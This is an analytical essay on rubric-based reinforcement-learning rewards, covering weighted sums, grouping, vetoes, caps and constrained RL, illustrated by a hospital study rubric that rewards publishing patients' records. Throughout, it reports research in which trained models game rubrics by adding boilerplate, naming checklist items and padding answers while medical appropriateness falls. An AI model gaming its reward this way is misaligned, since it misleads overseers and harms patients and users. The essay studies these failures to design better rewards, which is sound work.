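| Plan | Power | Fairness: includes group 2 | Fairness: error at most 0.1 | Points with loose fairness criterion | Points with strict fairness criterion |
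|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from group 1 | met | unmet | unmet | 3 | 3 |
| 200 from each group | unmet | met | met | 3 | 3 |
| 960 from group 1, 10 from group 2 | met | met | unmet | 6 | 3 |

With the loose criterion, training would favour the plan with ten people. The strict criterion removes that advantage, but all three plans then tie. No plan within the budget satisfies both power and fairness, because power requires 785 people in total, fairness requires at least 100 from group 2, and meeting both requirements costs 108,500. The developer could raise the budget by 8,500 or relax the limit on the standard error to 0.12, which a plan with 714 people from group 1 and 71 from group 2 would meet. If neither change is acceptable, the choice between power and fairness depends on their weights.

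## Weighted sums and the exchange rates they set

In its general form, which allows negative weights for faults such as publishing patients' names, a weighted sum is:

reward = clip[(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / W⁺]

Here cⱼ is 1 if the plan fits criterion j, which for a negative criterion means the plan has the fault. W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

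The hospital rubric has no negative weights. Plan A, which publishes the patients' records, earns 3 points each for reproducibility, fair selection and statistical power, and 6 for the boilerplate criteria, for a total of 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Plan B, which keeps the records in a secure environment, earns 14 points, or 0.70. Plan C, which has no analysis, earns 11, or 0.55. Training on this reward would teach the model to publish patients' records.

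### How much of one norm buys a breach of another

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With privacy at 5 and each boilerplate criterion at 1, exposing the patients lowers the score as much as leaving out five standard statements. Compared with Plan B, Plan A loses 5 points for privacy but gains 3 for reproducibility and 3 for the statements that Plan B omits. The table shows what happens as the developer raises only the privacy weight.

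| Weight of privacy | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Plan B wins once privacy weighs more than 6, the total weight of everything Plan A offers in exchange. If privacy weighs more than 9, Plan C also beats Plan A, so the model does better by studying nothing than by doing an informative study that exposes patients. If privacy weighed more than 15, nothing could make up for a breach, and the weight would in effect rank privacy above all the other norms.

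These thresholds depend on the rest of the rubric. If someone added two boilerplate criteria that Plan A meets and Plan B fails, privacy would need a weight above 8 to protect the patients. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by sorting criteria into categories, scoring each category separately and averaging the results, so that a long list of minor criteria counts no more than a short one. In the hospital study, Plan A would still win by 0.80 to 0.70 if the six boilerplate criteria shared one category and each of the other four had its own.

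People who write rubrics don't always intend for a response to make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing model that a criterion is "Essential" if omitting it makes the response invalid. In a weighted sum, however, the omission lowers the score only by the criterion's weight, so an invalid response can still outscore a valid one.

Turning a norm into a penalty does not solve this. If the hospital rubric deducted 5 points for exposing patients instead of awarding 5 for protecting them, every plan would have 5 fewer points, out of a maximum of 15. Plan A would score 0.67, Plan B 0.60 and Plan C 0.40. GRPO would compute the same advantages from these rewards as before.

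Penalties make a difference only when the score is clipped, and then they can make the problem worse. A plan that exposed the patients and met only three boilerplate criteria would score −2, which clipping raises to 0. If the plan also broke a second rule with a penalty of 5, its reward would still be 0, so the model has no incentive to avoid further violations once a plan's reward is 0.

### The case for weighted sums

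The usual argument for weighted sums is that trade-offs are unavoidable. When norms conflict, any reward that ranks the plans sets some exchange rate between the norms, and a weighted sum at least makes that rate explicit and applies it consistently. It also favours plans that remove the conflict. If Plan B let outsiders send in their code, it would meet the reproducibility criterion and score 0.85, well above Plan A. But this argument doesn't show which weights to use, and if Ross was right that there are no general rules for comparing duties, there may be no fixed weights that suit every case.

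A second premise is that small gains deserve credit. A plan with clearer documentation is slightly better, so a weighted sum gives it a slightly higher reward. This is reasonable for most norms, but some partial gains, such as enrolling ten people from a neglected group, are worth almost nothing.

The third premise is that training needs a dense signal, meaning that the rewards in a group differ often enough for the model to learn from them. Tyagi and colleagues tested this by training six models with each of two rewards, a weighted sum and an all-or-nothing reward that credits only perfect answers. The weighted sum raised the models' scores by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, while the all-or-nothing reward changed them by at most 0.2 points. On tasks with images, the weighted sum also produced more answers that met every required criterion, although the all-or-nothing reward credits only those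 answers.

Less extreme alternatives also did worse. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with a veto rule and with a rule based on the lowest criterion score. Equal weights gave three models average scores of 43.5, 58.0 and 65.5 across six benchmarks, against 40.6, 54.0 and 61.4 for the better of the two alternatives. These benchmarks measure general abilities such as writing and answering science questions, where one failed criterion rarely hurts anyone. The results are good evidence that sums help models learn, but they don't establish that sums protect patients.

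The last two premises support giving partial credit, but they don't show that a developer should add the scores. Multiplying them would also give partial credit, and it would penalise a plan that does very badly on one norm much more heavily than adding would.

### Harsanyi's argument and the independence of norms

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. He wanted to combine the welfare of different people, but the argument has the same form if norms take the place of people:

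1. The overall value of a gamble between plans is the average of the plans' values, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The score on each norm works in the same way.
3. If two gambles are equally good according to every norm, they are equally good overall.

Suppose one gamble gives a 50% chance of a plan that satisfies both privacy and reproducibility and a 50% chance of a plan that satisfies neither. A second gamble gives a 50% chance of satisfying only privacy and a 50% chance of satisfying only reproducibility. Each norm has an even chance in both gambles, so by premise 3 the gambles are equally good. If V is a plan's overall value, premise 1 then gives

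½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(privacy only) + ½V(reproducibility only)

and therefore

V(both) − V(reproducibility only) = V(privacy only) − V(neither)

Privacy adds the same value whether or not the study is reproducible. Extending this reasoning to more norms and to partial scores gives a weighted sum.

Premise 3 contains the independence assumption. Someone who thinks two norms are worth more together than separately will prefer the first gamble and so reject the premise. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, likewise notes that linear formulas assume "additive and largely independent contributions across criteria".

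Some research norms pass this test. For example, recording software versions is useful whether or not a study includes enough people from each group. But many of the norms discussed so far fail it.

Privacy, for example, matters because a study uses people's data. Plan C uses no such data but gets 5 points for privacy, the same as Plan B gets for keeping its records secure.

Harms can also combine. In the gallbladder example, publishing only the month of birth or only the year of the operation would leave many people who could be the colleague, but publishing both would leave only three or four.

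A weighted sum fails most clearly when openness conflicts with biosecurity, because publishing the full method makes a harmless study better and a hazardous one worse. A single weight for openness has the same sign in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them whatever its size.

A developer can sometimes restore independence by redrawing the criteria. For example, one criterion for the smallest number of people who share any published combination of attributes could replace separate criteria for each attribute. This is harder when one criterion is a prerequisite for another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that plain sums in such cases give undeserved credit and amplify the judge's mistakes. A plan might earn points for choosing a sensible value of ε, for instance, even though it never adds noise to the data.

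### Compromises that no weights can select

Even if two norms are independent, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three plans have the following scores for privacy and reproducibility:

- Closed: (1, 0)
- Open: (0, 1)
- Compromise: (0.45, 0.45)

Let a be the weight on privacy and b the weight on reproducibility, with neither negative and at least one positive. The closed plan scores a, the open plan scores b, and the compromise scores 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half their sum, so the better of the two extreme plans scores at least 0.5(a + b) and beats the compromise whatever the weights.

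Yet neither extreme plan is better than the compromise on both norms, and someone who thinks every study needs a reasonable amount of each would choose the compromise. A rule that picks the plan with the highest minimum score would choose it too, since its lowest score is 0.45 and each extreme plan's is 0. If the compromise scored 0.55 on both norms, a weighted sum would select it only when privacy had between 45% and 55% of the total weight.

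Defenders of weighted sums can reply that a laboratory shouldn't want the compromise, because alternating between the closed and open plans would average (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both norms.

But this average describes the laboratory's record, not any patient's situation. If the laboratory ran 100 studies with 1,000 patients each, it would publish everything from 50 of them, exposing 50,000 people, and nobody could rerun the other 50. The exposed patients would gain nothing from the secrecy of the other studies.

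Whether alternating is still better depends on what a privacy score of 0.45 means. If it means that 55% of the patients are exposed, the compromise exposes 55,000 people and alternating does less harm. If it means that an attacker could narrow each record down to a few dozen people, the compromise exposes almost nobody. The defenders' reply holds only under Harsanyi's second premise, under which a score of 0.5 is exactly as good as a 50% chance of complete privacy, and a judge who gives a plan 0.5 for privacy is unlikely to mean that.

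Training wouldn't produce the alternation anyway. If one weight is even slightly larger than the other, the same extreme plan wins every time.

### How the judge changes the weights

The exchange rate also depends on how well the judge recognises each violation. Suppose it marks privacy as met in 90% of the plans that protect patients, but also in 50% of those that don't, because leaks are hard to spot. Protecting patients then raises the expected total by 40% of privacy's weight, or 2 points instead of 5. If the judge makes no mistakes on the other criteria, Plan A's expected lead over Plan B grows from 1 point to 4. For Plan B to win on average, privacy would need a weight above 15.

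Fan, Wu and colleagues analyse this effect in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain. When Mistral-7B, a small language model, gave yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore equalise the gains only if the judge is always right.

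One remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues tried this using correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of answer groups that the rewards put entirely in the right order fell in five of six settings, in one case from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion that the judge can barely assess also magnifies the judge's errors on it. In the privacy example, dividing by a gain of 0.4 would make every mistake two and a half times as large.

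Clipping extreme scores worked better. For each group of answers, they found a typical low and a typical high score and clipped any scores outside that range. With a stronger judge, this raised accuracy on the harder of their two datasets from 37.0% to 42.1%. Training Mistral-7B on the clipped scores raised its result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 after training on the unclipped scores.

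They also found that the importance weights supplied with one dataset did no better than equal weights, raising accuracy in four of ten settings and lowering it in four. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the tests defined the correct ranking of answers by how many criteria each met, which favours equal weights.

### Weights that change during training

The influence of a criterion also changes as the model learns. *CompoWorld* (2026) writes the GRPO advantage in a form that shows why. Leaving out a small constant, the advantage of plan i is

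Aᵢ = [w₁(cᵢ₁ − p₁) + … + wₖ(cᵢₖ − pₖ)] / (total weight × standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where pⱼ is the share of the group's plans that meet criterion j. A criterion's term is zero when all the plans tie on it.

Tyagi and colleagues measured how common this is by giving 1,300 prompts to two untrained models. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in the group, and between 20% and 33% by none. Between 45% and 51% of the weight within categories was on criteria that gave the model no training signal at that point. The weights people had assigned were almost unrelated to how much the answers differed, and about half of the most important criteria gave no signal.

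Several methods therefore move weight to the criteria on which the model can still improve. POW3R, from Tyagi and colleagues, multiplies each weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, depending on how much the answers differ on that criterion. Compared with a fixed weighted sum, it raised one model's average rubric score from 47.1% to 48.8% and the share of answers meeting every required criterion from 17.9% to 20.2%. It also reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

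Huang and colleagues observed that models master easy criteria such as fluency early, while hard ones lag behind. Their method, Focal Reward, therefore lowers a criterion's weight as its score rises. It multiplies the weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is the criterion's average score as a fraction of the maximum, with better answers counting more in the average. For one model, the average score on hard criteria rose from 3.24 out of 10 before training to 5.24 after training with fixed weights and 5.71 with Focal Reward. Scores on easy criteria were nearly the same under the two methods, at 9.51 and 9.50.

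These results are encouraging for criteria that don't conflict, but reweighting also changes the exchange rates. Suppose privacy and reproducibility are in the same category, every plan protects privacy, and half of the plans are reproducible. Because the model already protects privacy every time, POW3R would move privacy's weight from 5 towards 3.35 over repeated passes through the data, and reproducibility's from 3 towards 4.5. A plan that gave up privacy for reproducibility would then gain more reward than it lost.

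Focal Reward could change the relative weights much more. If P were 0.95 for privacy and 0.5 for reproducibility, reproducibility would count 60 times as much as privacy. Privacy would regain weight once violations became common, but by then the model would have been learning to commit them.

With fixed weights, such help is unnecessary for a criterion that every plan meets. If one plan in sixteen exposes patients, its privacy term is 5 × (0 − 0.94), or −4.7, which is nearly the full penalty. A developer who wants adaptive weights could exempt privacy from them or put it in its own category, since POW3R keeps each category's share of the reward constant. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to preserve priorities by sorting criteria into four classes of severity, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and adjusting weights for whole groups of similar criteria. DIVA, a comparison method in *Rubric Rewards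 from Item Response Theory* (2026), replaces the stated weights with ones based on how much each criterion's verdicts vary.

### Do higher totals mean better work?

Even carefully chosen weights are useful only if better work gets a higher total. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study of legal work as evidence that rubrics can miss what experts recognise as quality. In that study, rubric totals had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the correct ordering, versus 0.908 when people compared answers in pairs.

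In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. Then 51 lawyers judged the answers, sometimes by scoring them against an expert-written rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two. The correlations show only how well each method recovered the levels set in the instructions. They don't show how well rubrics agree with experts, because lawyers made both sets of judgements.

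The difference is also smaller for individual judgements. The better answer won 66.9% of the direct comparisons and 54.2% of the comparisons based on rubric totals, where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation shows a much larger difference because it pools the judgements on each task, which turns a modest but consistent preference into a nearly perfect ranking.

Length explains part of the advantage. The excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. When Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one, the excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. This association may reflect a bias toward longer answers, or the longer answers may have contained more useful analysis.

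The rubrics still did poorly, perhaps partly because single criteria rarely separated the answers. When the lawyers' scores for two quality levels were compared criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer more often got more points. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, its deductions also cancelled out the extra points that better answers had earned, and removing the negative criteria made its rankings much more accurate. Removing them made little difference for the lawyers.

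Unreliable verdicts are probably not the whole explanation, because judges can do reasonably well on single criteria. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, a language model agreed with the majority of four experts with a kappa of 0.54, while the experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.43. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority is less erratic than any one expert and the researchers had selected the judge for its agreement with the experts.

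Doctors in *ClinConsensus* (2026) also agreed substantially across 82,500 pairs of verdicts on medical answers, but they agreed less about some models' answers than others. Many of the disputed answers were plausible overall but left important details implicit, such as when a patient needs emergency care. Research plans that promise to protect patients without explaining how could cause similar disagreement.

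## Boilerplate compliance that makes up for real violations

A plan can break a critical criterion and win back the lost points by meeting criteria that standard wording satisfies. In the hospital study, Plan A publishes the patients' records and still beats Plan B, which keeps them private, by 15 points to 14. If the developer deleted the six boilerplate criteria, Plan B would win by 11 points to 9.

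Plan B would win by 17 points to 15 if it added the three missing statements, and a model that had fully mastered the rubric would write that version. But the problem may persist during training, because a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as a reminder to stay hydrated, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the model could write the reminder before training.

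The model therefore tends to learn to earn the easy points first. It can include a paragraph on limitations in almost any attempt, but it very rarely finds a plan that protects privacy and keeps the study reproducible. By the time every plan contains the paragraph and it no longer affects training, the model may have stopped writing plans that protect the patients, leaving none to reward. Long rubrics make this worse because there is nearly always another easy criterion left to meet.

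### What an ethical flaw costs

Goel and colleagues' rule scores a plan on ten equally weighted criteria, and an ethical flaw voids only the criteria whose part of the plan contains it. A flaw that affects one criterion therefore lowers the score by at most 0.1 out of 1. A plan with such a flaw that would otherwise meet eight criteria still scores 0.7, higher than a plan with no ethical flaws that meets six. Going over the word limit lowers the score by a full point, ten times as much.

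The flaw doesn't lower the score if that part of the plan already fails for another reason, such as being vague. This can happen often. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded plans from a smaller model that Goel and colleagues trained, it passed only 29.7% of the criteria. At that rate, a flaw in one randomly chosen part would lower the score by about 0.03 on average. The judge used in training was probably more lenient, in which case the flaw would lower the score more.

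A flaw that affects the whole plan, such as a dataset collected without consent, could void all ten criteria. So the penalty depends on how much of the plan the flaw affects, not on how much harm it would do.

Rubrics written by experts also take few points off for a single failure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 of them, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. A language model simulated five experts, who voted on which criteria were essential. A response that failed only the least heavily weighted essential criterion would keep, on average, 95% of the maximum score.

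Essential criteria carried about 84% of the total weight, but this weight was divided among so many criteria that failing one could lower the score very little. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the panel tended to rate the more heavily weighted criteria as less essential. Since the panel was simulated, some of these disagreements may be its mistakes.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

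*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct evidence that training exploits this weakness. The researchers used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on public collections of questions and rubrics, with separate models for medicine, science, writing and general dialogue. They ran the main experiments with three random seeds. A typical medical rubric had about 30 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum.

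DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, scored the medical answers on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind of criteria the models were trained to meet. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training. These test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

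Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

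DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did, scoring 0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of the clear-cut comparisons and the other in 94%. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a much smaller fall in appropriateness, of 8.2 points, so a developer using a similar judge would have underestimated the damage.

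The incentive was visible before training. The researchers took the model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and scored them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1. A model that dropped its key advice and named one more item would therefore gain about 6 points.

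A developer could run the same test on a research rubric by taking a sound plan, changing it to publish the patients' records, adding a few standard statements, and checking whether the reward rises.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, changes how the verdicts combine. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

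reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here Wⱼ is the combined weight of the criteria in group j, and gⱼ is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. Meeting one criterion adds nothing to the reward unless the answer also meets all the others in its group.

The language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a "failure clause", which states what makes an answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. In one example, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the original rubric's 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency has weight 59, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as non-urgent.

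The researchers compared ProRubric with several simpler changes. The table shows the results for the 4B model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
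| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria didn't help either. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to protect a norm by raising its weight, although a larger increase might have worked.

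Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A single overall rating and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group both did about as well as the original ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, not from requiring all of them to hold.

With ProRubric, the model still scored 17 points lower than before training. Criteria within a group can't make up for one another, but the groups' scores still add up, so the model can still earn more reward by including more material. Its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. The researchers also describe the result as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers were appropriate but met few of the specific criteria.

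Another of their experiments suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. They trained the model to imitate a published set of high-scoring answers, with no reward, and it reached an appropriateness of 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But imitation lowered the 8B version's score on a test of difficult science questions by 12 points, while reinforcement learning with either the weighted sum or ProRubric raised it by about 7.

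In the hospital rubric, grouping can help or hurt depending on which criteria share a group with privacy. Suppose privacy forms a group of weight 8 with boilerplate criteria 1–3, which all three plans meet. Plan A then loses 8 points for exposing the patients and scores 0.60, while Plan B still scores 0.70. But if privacy shares a group with boilerplate criteria 4–6, Plan B loses its privacy points because it omits those statements, so its score falls to 0.45 and Plan A wins with 0.60.

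A missing paragraph would then reduce the reward as much as exposing every patient would. The developer should therefore group privacy only with criteria that a plan must meet to protect patients, or apply a veto to privacy alone.

### Is the sum or the rubric to blame?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) but explained it differently. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak or a strong judge. With the weak judge, many of the gains were false. By the end of training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the first check. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

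Better judging only partly solved the problem. Evaluators who used the rubric preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same evaluators preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics were incomplete. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts and disclaimers an answer should include than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They point out that boilerplate disclaimers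 can satisfy many safety criteria. But this evidence is only correlational, and they ran each configuration once.

If this explanation is right, giving more weight to what answers should avoid might help. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with the same model and medical questions. After training with an ordinary weighted sum, a judge without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. Raising the weights of the "avoid this" criteria increased that figure to just 8.5%. On HealthBench, raising the weights brought no improvement, with 6.3% compared with 7.1% for the ordinary weighted sum.

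Their own method, FORK, worked much better. It divides an answer into sentences and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. It then combines precision P with recall R, the usual weighted share of criteria met. In its simplest form the reward is

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

This formula makes it hard for a high value of one quantity to offset a low value of the other. An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. With FORK, the answers were about 60% shorter than under the weighted sum and won 68.0% of the comparisons, while recall fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

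FORK would probably not protect the hospital's patients. A sentence saying that the team will publish the records with the code can be accurate, and it helps meet the reproducibility criterion, so it wouldn't lower the plan's precision. FORK discourages padding that the rubric doesn't require, but it counts a standard statement as necessary if a criterion requires it.

To test which explanation is right, someone could train models on the original rubrics and on more complete ones, each with and without grouping, and have physicians compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If missing criteria cause the decline, the more complete rubrics should prevent it even under a weighted sum. If the weighted sum causes it, the decline should occur with both sets of rubrics unless the criteria are grouped.

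*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a small version of this test. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Adding the criterion and switching to ProRubric each helped, and doing both helped most, so both explanations are probably partly right. The new criterion covered nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which should have given it an advantage, yet the model trained with the weighted sum still scored 20 points lower than it had before training.

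The balance also differs between subjects. Weighted sums lowered the science model's score on a broader measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which rewrites them, recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming an item earned no credit, but adding correct material that nobody had asked for still did. On writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points even with a weighted sum, and the researchers don't know why.

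For research norms, which explanation applies depends on whether the rubric covers the violation. The hospital rubric already has a privacy criterion with the largest weight, so Plan A wins because the scores are added together. If the reasoning trace quoted patients' records and no criterion covered the trace, the problem would be the missing criterion, and regrouping the existing ones would not help.

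Grouping also demands more of the judge. In about a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. A group is a criterion with many requirements, so a careless judge could see five standard statements about data protection and pass the whole group without noticing that the plan includes publishing the records.

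### When researchers change the wording but not the research

These training results all come from medical, science and general rubrics. No experiment appears to have tested whether models use boilerplate to make up for violations of research ethics. Goel and colleagues come closest. Their judge checked plans for ethical problems and found slightly fewer as training went on, but they did not test whether plans with ethical flaws made up the points elsewhere. There is more evidence on how human researchers respond to ethics requirements.

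In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and in about 10% of papers the researchers effectively opted out, for example by writing that the requirement was "not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues argue that researchers had an incentive to play down harms and little reason to think deeply about them, though some still did think deeply. The data can't show whether anyone changed their research because of the requirement.

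NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist the following year. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial that year in which authors could ask a language model to comment on their checklist answers before the deadline. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper again, they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. The model's verdict improved for only 13% of the rewritten justifications, compared with 7% of the answers that authors had left unchanged.

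Ethics was also the only question on which the model's verdicts varied about as much across repeated runs on the same paper as across different papers, so a reward based on them would be mostly noise.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked at whether the research itself changes. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. Nishi and colleagues found 446 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that later appeared in a new version. They compared the two versions of each paper.

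| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changes in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Changes to methods or procedures, such as removing identifiers or obtaining consent | 76 | 17% |

They also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This resembles how a model learns to write whatever the judge rewards.

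The 17% figure is an imperfect measure of how well ethics flags work. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and including them would make the effect larger. It also has no comparison group of unflagged papers, some of whose authors would have made similar changes anyway. Some flags may have been mistaken, since in most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern.

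Researchers also have a practical reason to change only the wording, because by the time of review they have usually collected the data and run the experiments. An AI system writing a plan hasn't done that work yet, so it can promise to keep records in a secure environment as easily as it can add a paragraph on limitations. That promise can become boilerplate too, unless someone checks what the system does with the records. The developer could adapt Nishi and colleagues' method by comparing the system's work before and after training, and recording whether it uses different data or gives different people access to them, or only describes the same study in more careful words.

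## Vetoes and hard constraints

A veto stops a plan from making up for a privacy breach by including standard statements. If a plan fails the criterion that carries the veto, its reward is zero or some other fixed low value, however many other criteria it meets. In the hospital study, a privacy veto cuts Plan A's score from 0.75 to 0. Plans B and C keep their scores of 0.70 and 0.55, so training now favours Plan B, which studies the disease without exposing anyone.

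Developers also use milder rules that cap the score of a plan with a violation or limit how often violations happen on average.

### Gates and caps

A developer usually writes a veto as a gate, a factor that multiplies the whole score:

reward = g × (weighted sum)

Here g is 1 if the plan meets the critical criterion and 0 if it fails. If there are several critical criteria, each has its own factor, and a single zero makes the whole reward zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses smaller gates for groups of criteria, where a failure loses only that group's weight.

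A cap sets a maximum score for any plan that fails the criterion:

reward = the smaller of the weighted sum and the cap

Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems*, use score caps to grade identity systems, not to train models. They noticed that a system could score fairly high while failing something critical. With the caps, a system without automated password recovery can score at most 40% on that mechanism and at most 80% on resilience overall. If a system fails several mandatory items, the lowest cap applies.

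A cap of 0.60 would put Plan A between Plan B and Plan C, which might suit a developer who thinks exposing patients is bad but doing no study is worse. A cap of 0.50 would put Plan A last. But caps penalise good plans more than bad ones. A plan that exposes the patients and would score only 0.30 without a cap loses nothing under either cap.

### Limits on average violations

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average rate or cost of violations below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models. People ranked answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones.

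They began with a constraint on every answer, that its cost must not exceed zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a constraint on the average cost. Training then looks for the model that minimises, and the multiplier λ that maximises,

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost + d)

where d sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. At any moment, the model is learning from the reward minus λ times the cost. This is a weighted sum in which the training process, not a person, has chosen the weight on harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness" and the limit a soft constraint.

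Suppose the limit lets 10% of plans expose patients. If exposing patients raises the reward, nothing in training pushes the rate below 10%. The breaches may also cluster, so that nearly every plan for a rare disease exposes its patients and plans for common diseases don't. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that one global constraint "fails to guarantee the local safety of specific states". Newer methods train a network to set a separate multiplier for each situation, but this makes the multipliers oscillate more during training.

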